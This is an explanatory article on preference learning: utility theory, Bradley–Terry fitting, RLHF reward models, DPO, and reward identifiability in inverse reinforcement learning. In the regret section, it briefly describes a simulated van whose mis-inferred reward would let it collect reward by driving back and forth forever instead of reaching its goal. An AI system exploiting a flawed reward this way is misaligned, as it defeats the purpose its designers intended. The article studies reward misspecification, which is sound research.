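# Learning human preferences from data: why inferred utilities can be inconsistent, context-dependent and biased

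## What preferences, utilities and reward models are

Preference learning means working out what people want from data about their choices, ratings and behaviour. It usually produces a function that gives every option a number, with higher numbers for the options people like better. Economists call this a utility function. When a trained model computes the numbers, machine-learning researchers call that model a reward model. A video site can use such a function to pick the next video, a robot can use one to decide between two ways of handing over a cup, and chatbot companies use one to train language models to give answers that people approve of.

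Economists and psychologists developed most of the theory between about 1890 and 1975, with shoppers, commuters and laboratory subjects in mind. Engineers later adopted it for machine learning, along with its assumptions about people.

### Preference orderings

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. If Ana prefers tea to coffee, that is a fact about Ana and does not make tea the better drink. She can state her preference by telling someone, or reveal it by choosing tea when offered both. Theorists usually require two further properties before they treat a set of such rankings as an ordering of all the options.

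The ordering must be complete, meaning that for any two options, Ana either prefers one or is indifferent between them. "I can't say" is not allowed. This is more demanding than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four. She could fill some gaps in her ranking by thinking longer or learning more. Others could be filled in several ways, with nothing to settle which, and a few may never be filled, as in the entry's example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If she has to answer on a form with only two buttons, she will still click one, and her click will look the same in the data as a click from someone who has a preference.

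The ordering must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The best-known argument for this requirement is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays a dealer to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The argument's weak point is its assumption that she will keep paying however many swaps she has already made, since a collector who notices the pattern can stop.

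Breaking transitivity can also seem quite natural. Suppose 1,000 cups of coffee stand in a row, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between every adjacent pair, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Strict preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a buyer is comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is noticeably nicer, box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue ball, and in each comparison the other balls don't differ enough to matter to her. Anyone who compares complicated things two at a time and decides by whichever feature stands out could form the same kind of cycle.

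### From an ordering to numbers

A utility function u represents an ordering if u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. For a short list of options, we can build one by giving each option the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If Ana ranks tea over coffee over water, tea gets 3, coffee 2 and water 1. In the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, Dean (2015) shows that preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by a utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive. The result also holds for infinite sets whose members can be put in a numbered list. A chatbot's possible answers can be listed this way because each is a finite string from a finite alphabet, so completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function over them.

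The result can fail for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose someone always prefers the job with the higher salary, however small the difference, and uses a private office only to break exact ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function fits them. Such a function would have to give each salary two numbers, a higher one with the office and a lower one without, and the intervals between these pairs could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more possible salaries than fractions. Dean uses an example of this form and gives the usual repair, due to the economist Gérard Debreu, which is to require preferences to be continuous, so that a small enough change in two options never overturns a strict preference between them. This matters more for a robot arm, which moves through continuous space, than for a chatbot.

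The numbers 3, 2 and 1 are an ordinal utility, which means that only their order is meaningful. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would represent Ana's preferences equally well. We therefore can't infer from 3, 2 and 1 that Ana likes tea three times as much as water, or that she prefers coffee to water by as much as she prefers tea to coffee.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to measure the size of the steps between ranked options. Suppose Ana can have either a coffee for certain or a ticket that wins tea with probability p and otherwise gets her water. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, we can set the utility of water at 0, tea at 1 and coffee at 0.7. The step from water to coffee is then more than twice the step from coffee to tea. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but differences in utility can be meaningfully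 compared, which makes the utility cardinal. *VNM Theorem*, a post by abramdemski on the forum LessWrong, sets out the theorem behind this method, which needs four axioms. Preferences over gambles must be complete, transitive and continuous, where continuity means that a tipping point such as Ana's 0.7 always exists. They must also satisfy independence: if she prefers one gamble to another, she still does when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. A person who satisfies all four chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

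The 0.7 measures how Ana trades one risk against another. Several founders of the theory warned against reading it as the amount of pleasure she gets from coffee. *Expected utility* (2002) reports that the statistician Leonard Savage told readers not to confuse the von Neumann–Morgenstern function with the older idea of utility in riskless situations, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Using the 0.7 for decisions that involve no risk requires a further argument.

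### Why economists turned to choices

In the older view, utility was pleasure itself. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham held that people aim at happiness in everything they do, and his followers inferred from introspection that utility exists. As McFadden (2013) writes in *The New Science of Pleasure*, "Pursuit of happiness explained everything, and predicted nothing." If every purchase is taken as proof that the buyer expected satisfaction, no purchase can count against the theory. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment, but no such instrument existed.

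Economists responded by assuming less about people's minds. Irving Fisher argued in 1892 that economists should not build a theory of psychology, and that whether a desire came from pleasure, duty or fear was two steps removed from the act of choice. Vilfredo Pareto concluded that without a way to measure quantities of pleasure, social scientists should use only rankings. The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* notes that people will laugh if asked how many units of happiness a banana would give them, but can say whether they would prefer a banana to an apple.

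In 1938 Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed to base the theory of consumer demand on choices alone. He complained that economists claimed to have given up utility as psychology but still made assumptions about tastes only because these led to plausible demand curves, which he considered circular. His proposal became the theory of revealed preference, in which choosing A when B was available counts as evidence that A is at least as good as B for the chooser. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, concludes from Samuelson's early papers that he was arguing for ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938, contrary to the usual account that he was a behaviourist who wanted mental states out of economics altogether. Most economists never adopted the version without mental states either, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view today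 again treats preferences as states of mind that can be ranked.

Dean warns against assuming that people, by definition, prefer what they choose. Inferring preferences from choices relies on a model in which people look at the whole menu and take the best thing on it, and this model can be wrong. A customer leaves a large wine shop with a bottle that is almost certainly not her favourite there, because she did not look at every shelf. A man who buys a screwdriver with a red handle one day and a blue one the next may not care about the colour. But if we allow for indifference, we could explain any set of choices by supposing that the person is indifferent between everything. If someone who is not indifferent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no single ordering explains her choices.

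The move to choices also had a drawback. McFadden notes that the theory Samuelson and John Hicks perfected left no room for ambiguity or uncertainty about a person's own tastes.

### Why choices vary, and what to do about it

A person asked the same question twice will sometimes give different answers. A preference ordering can explain this only as indifference. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that an option's effect on a person varies randomly around a typical value, and that she picks whichever option has the stronger effect at that moment. The closer two options' typical values are, the more often her choice between them will change.

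In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a simpler rule for pairs. Every option has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so an option of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same rule from an axiom and extended it to choices among more than two options. Under the extended rule, the odds of choosing A rather than B do not depend on which other options are available.

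Daniel McFadden brought these ideas into economics. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (McFadden, 2000), he explains that before the 1960s economists usually modelled a whole market as one representative consumer. That is awkward for choices such as bus or car, where each person takes one or the other rather than an average of the two. McFadden assumed that tastes differ across the population, so a change in fares leads some people to switch but not others. He recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to devise a practical way to put this into empirical models. His 1974 paper on the method became the standard reference.

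All of these are random utility models, or can take that form: a person picks the option with the highest utility after random error is added. If the errors are independent and follow one particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two options, exp is the exponential function, and β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably choices follow utility differences. This is the Bradley–Terry model, where A's strength is exp(βu(A)). Suppose u(A) is 2, u(B) is 1 and β is 1. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance of choosing A is 1/1.37, or 73%. With β at 3, the same difference in utility gives 95%. With β at 0, the chance is 50% whatever the utilities are. Doubling β and halving every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often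 fix β at 1 and let the scale of the utilities reflect how reliable the choices are.

In the formula, the size of a utility difference depends entirely on how inconsistently people choose. If Ana chose tea over coffee every time, the data would show that she ranks tea higher but give no finite estimate of how much higher. We can estimate the gap only because she sometimes chooses coffee. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive cardinal utilities differently, and the two methods need not agree.

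The formula also fits two different situations. A figure of 73% could describe one person who wavers and picks A 73% of the time, as Thurstone had in mind, or a crowd in which 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B, which is closer to McFadden's commuters. Once the answers are pooled, we can't tell from the percentage alone which situation it describes.

### Reward models and the assumptions behind them

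Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the Bradley–Terry model to language models. Developers first collect comparisons in which an annotator, usually a paid worker, sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. They then train a reward model, typically a copy of a language model altered to output a single score, until the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores in place of utilities, gives high probability to the annotators' choices. In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the language model moves from its original version. No human needs to read these answers, so any mistake in the scores directly affects the training.

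The last stage also requires more information than the annotators supplied, because it trains the model to achieve a high average score. Suppose a poor answer scores 0, a decent one 1 and an excellent one 3. A model that writes the poor and the excellent answer equally often averages 1.5, so it beats a model that reliably writes the decent one. Users might accept that gamble, but the annotators compared only finished answers, not gambles. Using their comparisons to evaluate gambles assumes that utilities for certain outcomes also apply to gambles. Savage and Arrow worried about the opposite inference, from utilities for gambles to utilities for certain outcomes.

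The procedure relies on two assumptions about people that behavioural research gives grounds for doubting. The first is that the annotator already has a preference between A and B before being asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some authors deny this and hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them. The second is that the answer reveals the annotator's preference and does not come from haste, politeness or a guess at what the employer wants to hear.

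The remaining assumption is that errors are random. Random errors tend to cancel out as the data grow, so developers can tolerate annotators who are occasionally careless. But errors that consistently favor one kind of answer do not cancel out. Suppose two answers are equally good, but annotators choose the longer one 73% of the time because it looks more thorough. With β at 1, fitting the formula gives the longer answer a utility about one unit higher than the other's. Collecting more comparisons would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

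## Fitting a utility to comparisons and ratings

To fit a Bradley–Terry model, we find the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it for chess in 1928, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Developers who train reward models still follow the same steps: they choose the items, collect judgments, write down the likelihood, maximise it and check the fit.

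### From choices to utilities

Suppose a developer wants utilities for three answers, A, B and C. She doesn't have to compare every pair, but however she splits the answers into two groups, each group must contain an answer that has beaten one from the other group. If A never lost, for example, its best-fitting utility would be infinite.

Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 trials, B beats C in 70 of 100, and nobody compares A with C. The likelihood is the probability of these results given a set of utilities. For the first pair, it is proportional to p⁷⁰(1 − p)³⁰, where p is the chance that A beats B, and it is highest when p is 0.7. With β at 1, this requires a utility difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The same holds for B and C, so if C's utility is set to 0, B's is about 0.85 and A's is about 1.69.

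These utilities also predict the result for A and C, the pair that nobody compared. A difference of 1.69 means that A should beat C 84.5% of the time. Odds multiply along a chain in this model, so 7 to 3 followed by 7 to 3 makes 49 to 9, which is the same 84.5%.

With more items, a computer maximises the likelihood. It can start with equal utilities and compare each item's actual number of wins with the number the model predicts. It raises the utility of any item that won more often than predicted, lowers the utility of any that won less often, and repeats this until the two numbers match for every item. The log-likelihood has only one peak, so the starting point doesn't affect the answer.

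### Checking the fit

Now suppose the developer does compare A with C, and A wins only 50 of 100. Across all its comparisons A has 120 wins, B has 100 and C has 80. Refitting gives utilities of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0, and the model now misses all three pairs:

| Pair | Observed | Fitted | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 57% | +13 |
| B over C | 70% | 57% | +13 |
| A over C | 50% | 63% | −13 |

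With 100 trials per pair, chance usually moves an observed percentage by about 5 points. Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which combines the three residuals, is about 22 with one degree of freedom. If the model were right, a value at least that large would occur about three times in a million.

The ranking does not show this, because it is A, B, C both before and after the new data. If A had beaten C 51 times instead of 50, the ranking would agree with the majority on every pair, but the residuals would still be about 13 points.

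The fitted utilities don't reveal the problem because, for a given number of comparisons per pair, they depend only on each item's total wins. If the results had been 57, 57 and 63 wins instead of 70, 70 and 50, A would still have 120 wins, B 100 and C 80. The utilities would be the same, but the model would fit almost perfectly. We can tell the two datasets apart only by looking at the residuals for each pair.

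Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, turn this check into a formal test. They square each pair's residual, weight it by the number of comparisons and add up the results. The older approach, from 1940, counts cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Singh and Davidov planted two overlapping cycles in a simulation with 30 items and 10 comparisons per pair, where each comparison recorded a margin as well as a winner. Cycle counting detected the misfit in 8% of runs and the residual test in 82%. They also rejected a single scale of team strength in each of the nine professional basketball seasons they analysed. They offer a version for Bradley–Terry data too, but consider it unfinished because it does not fully account for outcomes that are only wins and losses.

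Tests of this kind work only if the comparisons form a loop. If people compare only A with B and B with C, the model fits perfectly, however they would compare A with C. A dataset with one pair of answers for each prompt has no loops. Developers can still look for misfit in such data, but they have to assume that different prompts have something in common.

### Pairs, rankings and ratings

A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit of information. A ranking of four answers has 24 possible orders, so it supplies up to about 4.6 bits, and it implies a result for all six pairs. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of the four answers, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two.

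An annotator who ranks answers cannot report a cycle, so the residuals miss some of the inconsistency that separate comparisons would have revealed. She also has to order the answers she dislikes, even if she only has an opinion about the best one. If she ranks four answers in a hurry, all six implied comparisons become less reliable together, so a developer who counts them as six independent judgments will be too confident.

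Numerical ratings need only one judgment per answer. They can also show how much better one answer is than another and allow comparisons between answers to different prompts. But this works only if people use the scale in the same way. One person's 4 may be another's 3, and two answers of different quality may both get a 4. Even a single person's ratings can imply a different order from their rankings of the same items.

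Some forms combine comparisons with ratings. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF, describes the most common format as a scale for comparing answers, running for example from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale that did not allow ties. The developers reduced each rating to a win for A or B before training the reward model. This discarded the strength of preference that annotators had reported, so the fit had to estimate it from the pattern of wins.

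### Reward models

In the examples so far, each item's utility was a separate parameter. This doesn't work for a chatbot, because nobody will have compared most of the answers it produces. A neural reward model computes the score from an answer's content, so it can score answers that were not in its training data.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that fitting a utility to comparisons could work for complicated behaviour. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and chose the clip they preferred. They could also mark the clips as equally good, which counted as half a win each, or say that they couldn't compare them, and the researchers then dropped the pair. A reward model scored every moment, and the sum of the scores over each clip took the place of utility in the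 Bradley–Terry formula. Meanwhile, the robot or game-playing program trained on the latest scores and produced new clips to judge. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the data and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way made the results worse. They also assumed that 10% of answers were random clicks. Under the ordinary formula, a mistake is almost impossible when the difference in reward is large, but people still make mistakes on easy questions.

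For language models, the loss for a single comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the annotator preferred, y₂ is the other answer, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the likelihood. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gave the annotator's choice a 73% chance and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores almost three times as hard. The random-click allowance matters most for extreme cases. When the model gives the annotator's choice a chance of only 0.1%, the loss is 6.9, but with the allowance it is about 3.0, so one slip does much less damage.

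The average loss can also show a poor fit that accuracy does not. In the example with 70, 70 and 50 wins, a model that always picks the higher-ranked answer is right 63% of the time, and so is a model that predicts the exact frequencies. But the fitted Bradley–Terry model has an average loss of 0.675, compared with 0.638 for the exact frequencies and 0.693 for guessing 50% every time. The fitted model thus achieves only about a third of the possible improvement over guessing. On real data nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, but a developer can check which of two models has the lower loss on comparisons that neither was trained on.

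In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this kind of reward model to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their reward model scored each answer as a whole, whereas Christiano and colleagues' model had scored each moment of a clip.

Current practice follows the same outline, though developers publish little about it. According to Lambert, they prefer comparisons between answers from recent versions of the model they are training, because each model's answers have their own patterns and a reward model is more reliable on text similar to its training data. Companies often buy the judgments from outside suppliers, and a small contract costs about $500,000. A contract might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches while they settle the instructions.

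Many teams now use another language model to judge at least part of the data, and in mathematics a program can produce the comparisons by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the newest models is unknown. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all of their human preference data and their methods for collecting it. Outsiders therefore can't run the checks described above on the data behind most chatbots.

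### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They started from the last stage of RLHF, where the balance between high reward and the penalty for moving away from the original language model has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability after ideal training. The optimisation strength λ measures how strongly training favours high reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add to 1. Rafailov and colleagues write 1/β where this formula has λ, but their β is the weight of the penalty and does not measure how reliably people choose.

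Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one reward from another:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = (1/λ) · [log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))]

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes the right-hand side into the reward model's loss and trains the language model to minimise that loss. The language model's own probabilities replace the scores. In tests on summaries, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as existing methods. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF.

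DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry model, so it is also affected when people don't choose the way that model assumes. The trained model also depends heavily on λ. Suppose annotators prefer one of two answers 70% of the time, and the original model gives both equal probability. With λ at 1, the ideal trained model writes the preferred answer 2.3 times as often as the other. With λ at 10, it writes the preferred answer nearly 4,800 times as often, even though 30% of the judgments favored the other one.

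Another problem arises when annotators judge each pair only once. The winner has never lost to the other option, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between their utilities grows, much as A's utility grew without bound when A never lost. Evidence from similar pairs and the developer's decision about when to stop training keep the gap finite.

### What the comparisons can't determine

Even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, unlimited comparisons would not determine the reward completely. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so we can add 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt without changing any predictions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this doesn't affect the ideal trained model either, because its choice among answers to a prompt depends only on the differences between their scores. It does matter if someone compares scores across prompts, since a poem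 that scores 5 isn't necessarily better than tax advice that scores 3.

The scale of the utilities is also undetermined, because multiplying them by a constant and dividing β by the same constant gives the same predictions. Fixing β at 1 hides this ambiguity without resolving it. If annotators choose the better answer 90% of the time on medical questions and 60% of the time on poems, the fitted utility differences with β = 1 are 2.2 and 0.4. People may care over five times as much about the medical answers, or they may just find them easier to judge.

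The distinction matters in training because the push towards an answer depends on λ multiplied by the reward. If annotators become half as reliable, the fitted rewards shrink by half, and the same λ pushes the language model half as hard. A developer can compensate by raising λ, but she can't learn from the comparisons alone whether she should. The usual fit also gives every annotator the same β, so it may treat disagreement between people as carelessness.

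### Reward or regret

A comparison is informative only if we know what the person was comparing. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and argue that people often judge something else. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes the wall with a scrape. The first car has collected more reward so far, since only the second has been penalized for damage. Most of us would still say the second did better.

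Their alternative is regret, the amount by which a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best available actions. When chance plays no part,

regret = V(start) − (reward collected + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given position. The speeding car has high regret because its end position is so bad. Where chance does play a part, regret depends on the decision and ignores how it turned out, so buying a lottery ticket can be a mistake even if the ticket wins.

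To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught subjects a game about driving a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. The subjects then compared short stretches of driving. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. When the researchers held the difference in collected reward constant, subjects still tended to prefer the van that had improved its position.

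The reward we infer depends on which preference model we choose. Suppose a van receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a person who judged by partial return would be indifferent. A person who judges by regret assigns 0 to the first clip and 4 to the second, because each step away earns −1 and adds another step to the journey. With β at 1, she picks the first clip 98% of the time.

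If a developer fits her choices on the assumption that she judges by partial return, he needs a reward difference of 4 between the clips to explain them. A score of 0 for each step forward and −2 for each step back would fit, although the true reward is −1 in both cases. Scores of 2 and 0 would fit equally well, because adding a constant to every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length. But a van trained on those last scores could collect 2 on every round trip by driving back and forth forever, so it would have no incentive to reach its destination.

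Adding the same constant to the utility of every whole answer to a prompt is harmless, but adding one to every step can change which behaviour is best when the system can decide how many steps to take. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on partial return cannot in general identify the right behaviour in such tasks, however many we collect. If people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons covering every possible pair of stretches are enough to identify it.

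In 100 simulated versions of the game, where each model learned from choices that followed its own assumption, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model at every dataset size. With human preferences, the regret model did better on small datasets, and both models reached near-optimal driving on large ones. The researchers had collected some of the human data specifically to help the partial return model. Without those data, it produced driving worse than random moves.

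This evidence comes from only one simple game, and the subjects had learned its rules and payoffs before they judged anything. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which will often be false when the task is difficult. The two models also predict the same preferences when both stretches start from the same position, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two finished answers to a single question nearly meet these conditions if the user doesn't reply. In a longer conversation, an annotator comparing two replies may also consider where each would lead. If she does, a developer who assumes she judged only the replies will infer the wrong reward.

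## Inferring a reward from behaviour

People also show what they want through their behaviour, without comparing or rating anything. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal control system could recover the costs it minimises.

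Copying a person's behaviour fails when circumstances change, and the copy does no better than the original. A car that copies a London driver will drive on the left in Paris. If an engineer instead knows that the driver wants to arrive soon and avoid collisions, she can work out what the car should do in either city.

### From actions to rewards

Suppose Ben spends each evening either jogging or watching television. If he jogs he sleeps well, and if he watches television he sleeps badly. The evening and the two kinds of night are states, and jogging and watching television are actions. A reward function r gives a number to each action in each state, and a night's sleep can carry a reward too. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts when it comes one step later. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 2 on the next step is worth 1.8 now. The full worth of an action is

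Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the value of being there, and E averages over the states the action might lead to.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, and a person's planner is their own decision-making. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), we watch a person until we know their policy, assume a planner for them, and search for reward functions that this planner would turn into that policy.

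In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed agent plans perfectly. If Ben always jogs and plans perfectly, the Q of jogging must be at least as high as the Q of watching television. Each rejected action in each state adds a similar inequality. Many reward functions satisfy all of them, so Ng and Russell used linear programming to find the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Perfect planning is a strict assumption because, like a preference ordering, it can explain choices that vary from evening to evening only as indifference.

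Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed a Bayesian version in 2007. The observer starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function and updates it after seeing what Ben does:

P(r | actions) ∝ P(actions | r) · P(r)

This requires a likelihood, the probability of an action given a reward. The usual choice is

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b that are available. This is Luce's choice rule from the 1950s with Q in place of utility, and researchers call a person who follows it noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. Suppose we consider only two reward functions equally likely at first. Under one, jogging has a Q that is 1 higher than television's, and under the other it is 1 lower. With β at 1, the first predicts that Ben jogs 73% of the time and the second 27%. If he jogs on three evenings out of three, the odds in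 favour of the first are about 20 to 1. If he then watches television once, they fall to about 7 to 1.

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that people seek reward but otherwise act as randomly as possible. This assumption leads to the same kind of exponential formula, and the method searches for the single reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that practitioners prefer it to the Bayesian version because it scales better to large problems. However, a single best estimate doesn't show how many other reward functions fit almost as well.

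### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

With a perfect planner, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, since every action is then optimal. Noisy choices narrow down the reward further, because how often each action is chosen depends on the differences in Q. If Ben jogs on 73% of evenings and β is 1, jogging must have a Q about 1 higher than television's. But Q combines the reward Ben gets now with the reward he gets later, and his choices don't show how much comes from each.

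He may enjoy jogging, scoring it 1 above television, and not care how he sleeps. Or he may dislike jogging, scoring it 0.8 below television, but value a good night's sleep at 2. The sleep comes a step later, so it is discounted to 1.8, and jogging's total advantage is again 1. Both explanations predict that he jogs 73% of the time, so watching him for longer would not show which is right.

Cao and colleagues show how large this ambiguity is. Write down any number v(s) for each state. Then

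r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

is a reward function that would lead a noisily rational person to follow exactly the observed policy π, and v(s) is the value she would place on each state. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function contains 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each state must add to 1. We are free to choose the remaining 100.

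Moving reward between the present and the future like this is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that if we pick a number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step, the optimal policies stay the same in every environment. For Ben, we can set Φ to −2 for a good night and 0 elsewhere. The reward for jogging then falls from 1 to −0.8 and the reward for the good night rises from 0 to 2, which turns the first story into the second.

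We can separate the two explanations by watching Ben somewhere else. Suppose he stays in a noisy hotel where he sleeps badly whatever he does. He still jogs 73% of the time if he enjoys jogging, but 31% if he does it only for the sleep. We could also watch someone with the same tastes who cares less about the future. With γ at 0.5, that person would still jog 73% of the time if they enjoy it, but 55% if they do it only for the sleep.

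Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two noisily rational people have the same reward function but different discount factors, or act in environments that differ enough, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. If shaping the reward differently for each environment can produce the same altered reward in both, we can't rule out that reward from the two policies. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the constant "impossible to get rid of" by observing policies alone. The constant makes no difference when people act indefinitely, as Cao and colleagues assume for this result, but it can matter when a system decides how long a task lasts,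 as with the van that could collect reward by driving back and forth.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. The number of environments she needs to determine a reward over d states to within an error of ε then grows only with log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of environments.

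These results depend on conditions that are hard to meet outside a simulation. The observer must know each person's β and γ, and be sure that two people share tastes or that one person's tastes stay the same when he moves. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. The hotel helps only if the reward for jogging doesn't depend on what follows it. If we allow a strange preference, with a reward of −0.8 for jogging before a good night and 1 for jogging before a bad one, it predicts 73% both at home and in the hotel.

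How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Both stories about Ben are adequate for predicting his evenings at home, but they lead to different recommendations in the hotel. Researchers call a reward partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a set of possible rewards, as in Ben's case. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies this problem together with the problem of having the wrong model of the person.

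### When the planner is unknown too

So far we have assumed that we know how Ben turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's skills, biases and mistakes. They also assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

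Imagine a strong chess player. Here are four explanations of her moves:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: picks the moves that best serve her reward | R: she wants to win |
| Anti-rational: picks the moves that serve her reward worst | −R: she wants to lose |
| Indifferent: makes these moves whatever her reward is | 0: she wants nothing |
| Greedy: picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she would make, 0 for any other |

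All four predict every move she will ever make. Any reward function is compatible with her play, because we can pair it with the indifferent planner.

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a planner and its reward becomes a program for the policy if we add one short step that applies the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But we can turn that program into the indifferent explanation by adding a few instructions that set the reward to zero and make the planner ignore it. The greedy explanation also needs only a few extra instructions. Both are therefore among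 the shortest explanations.

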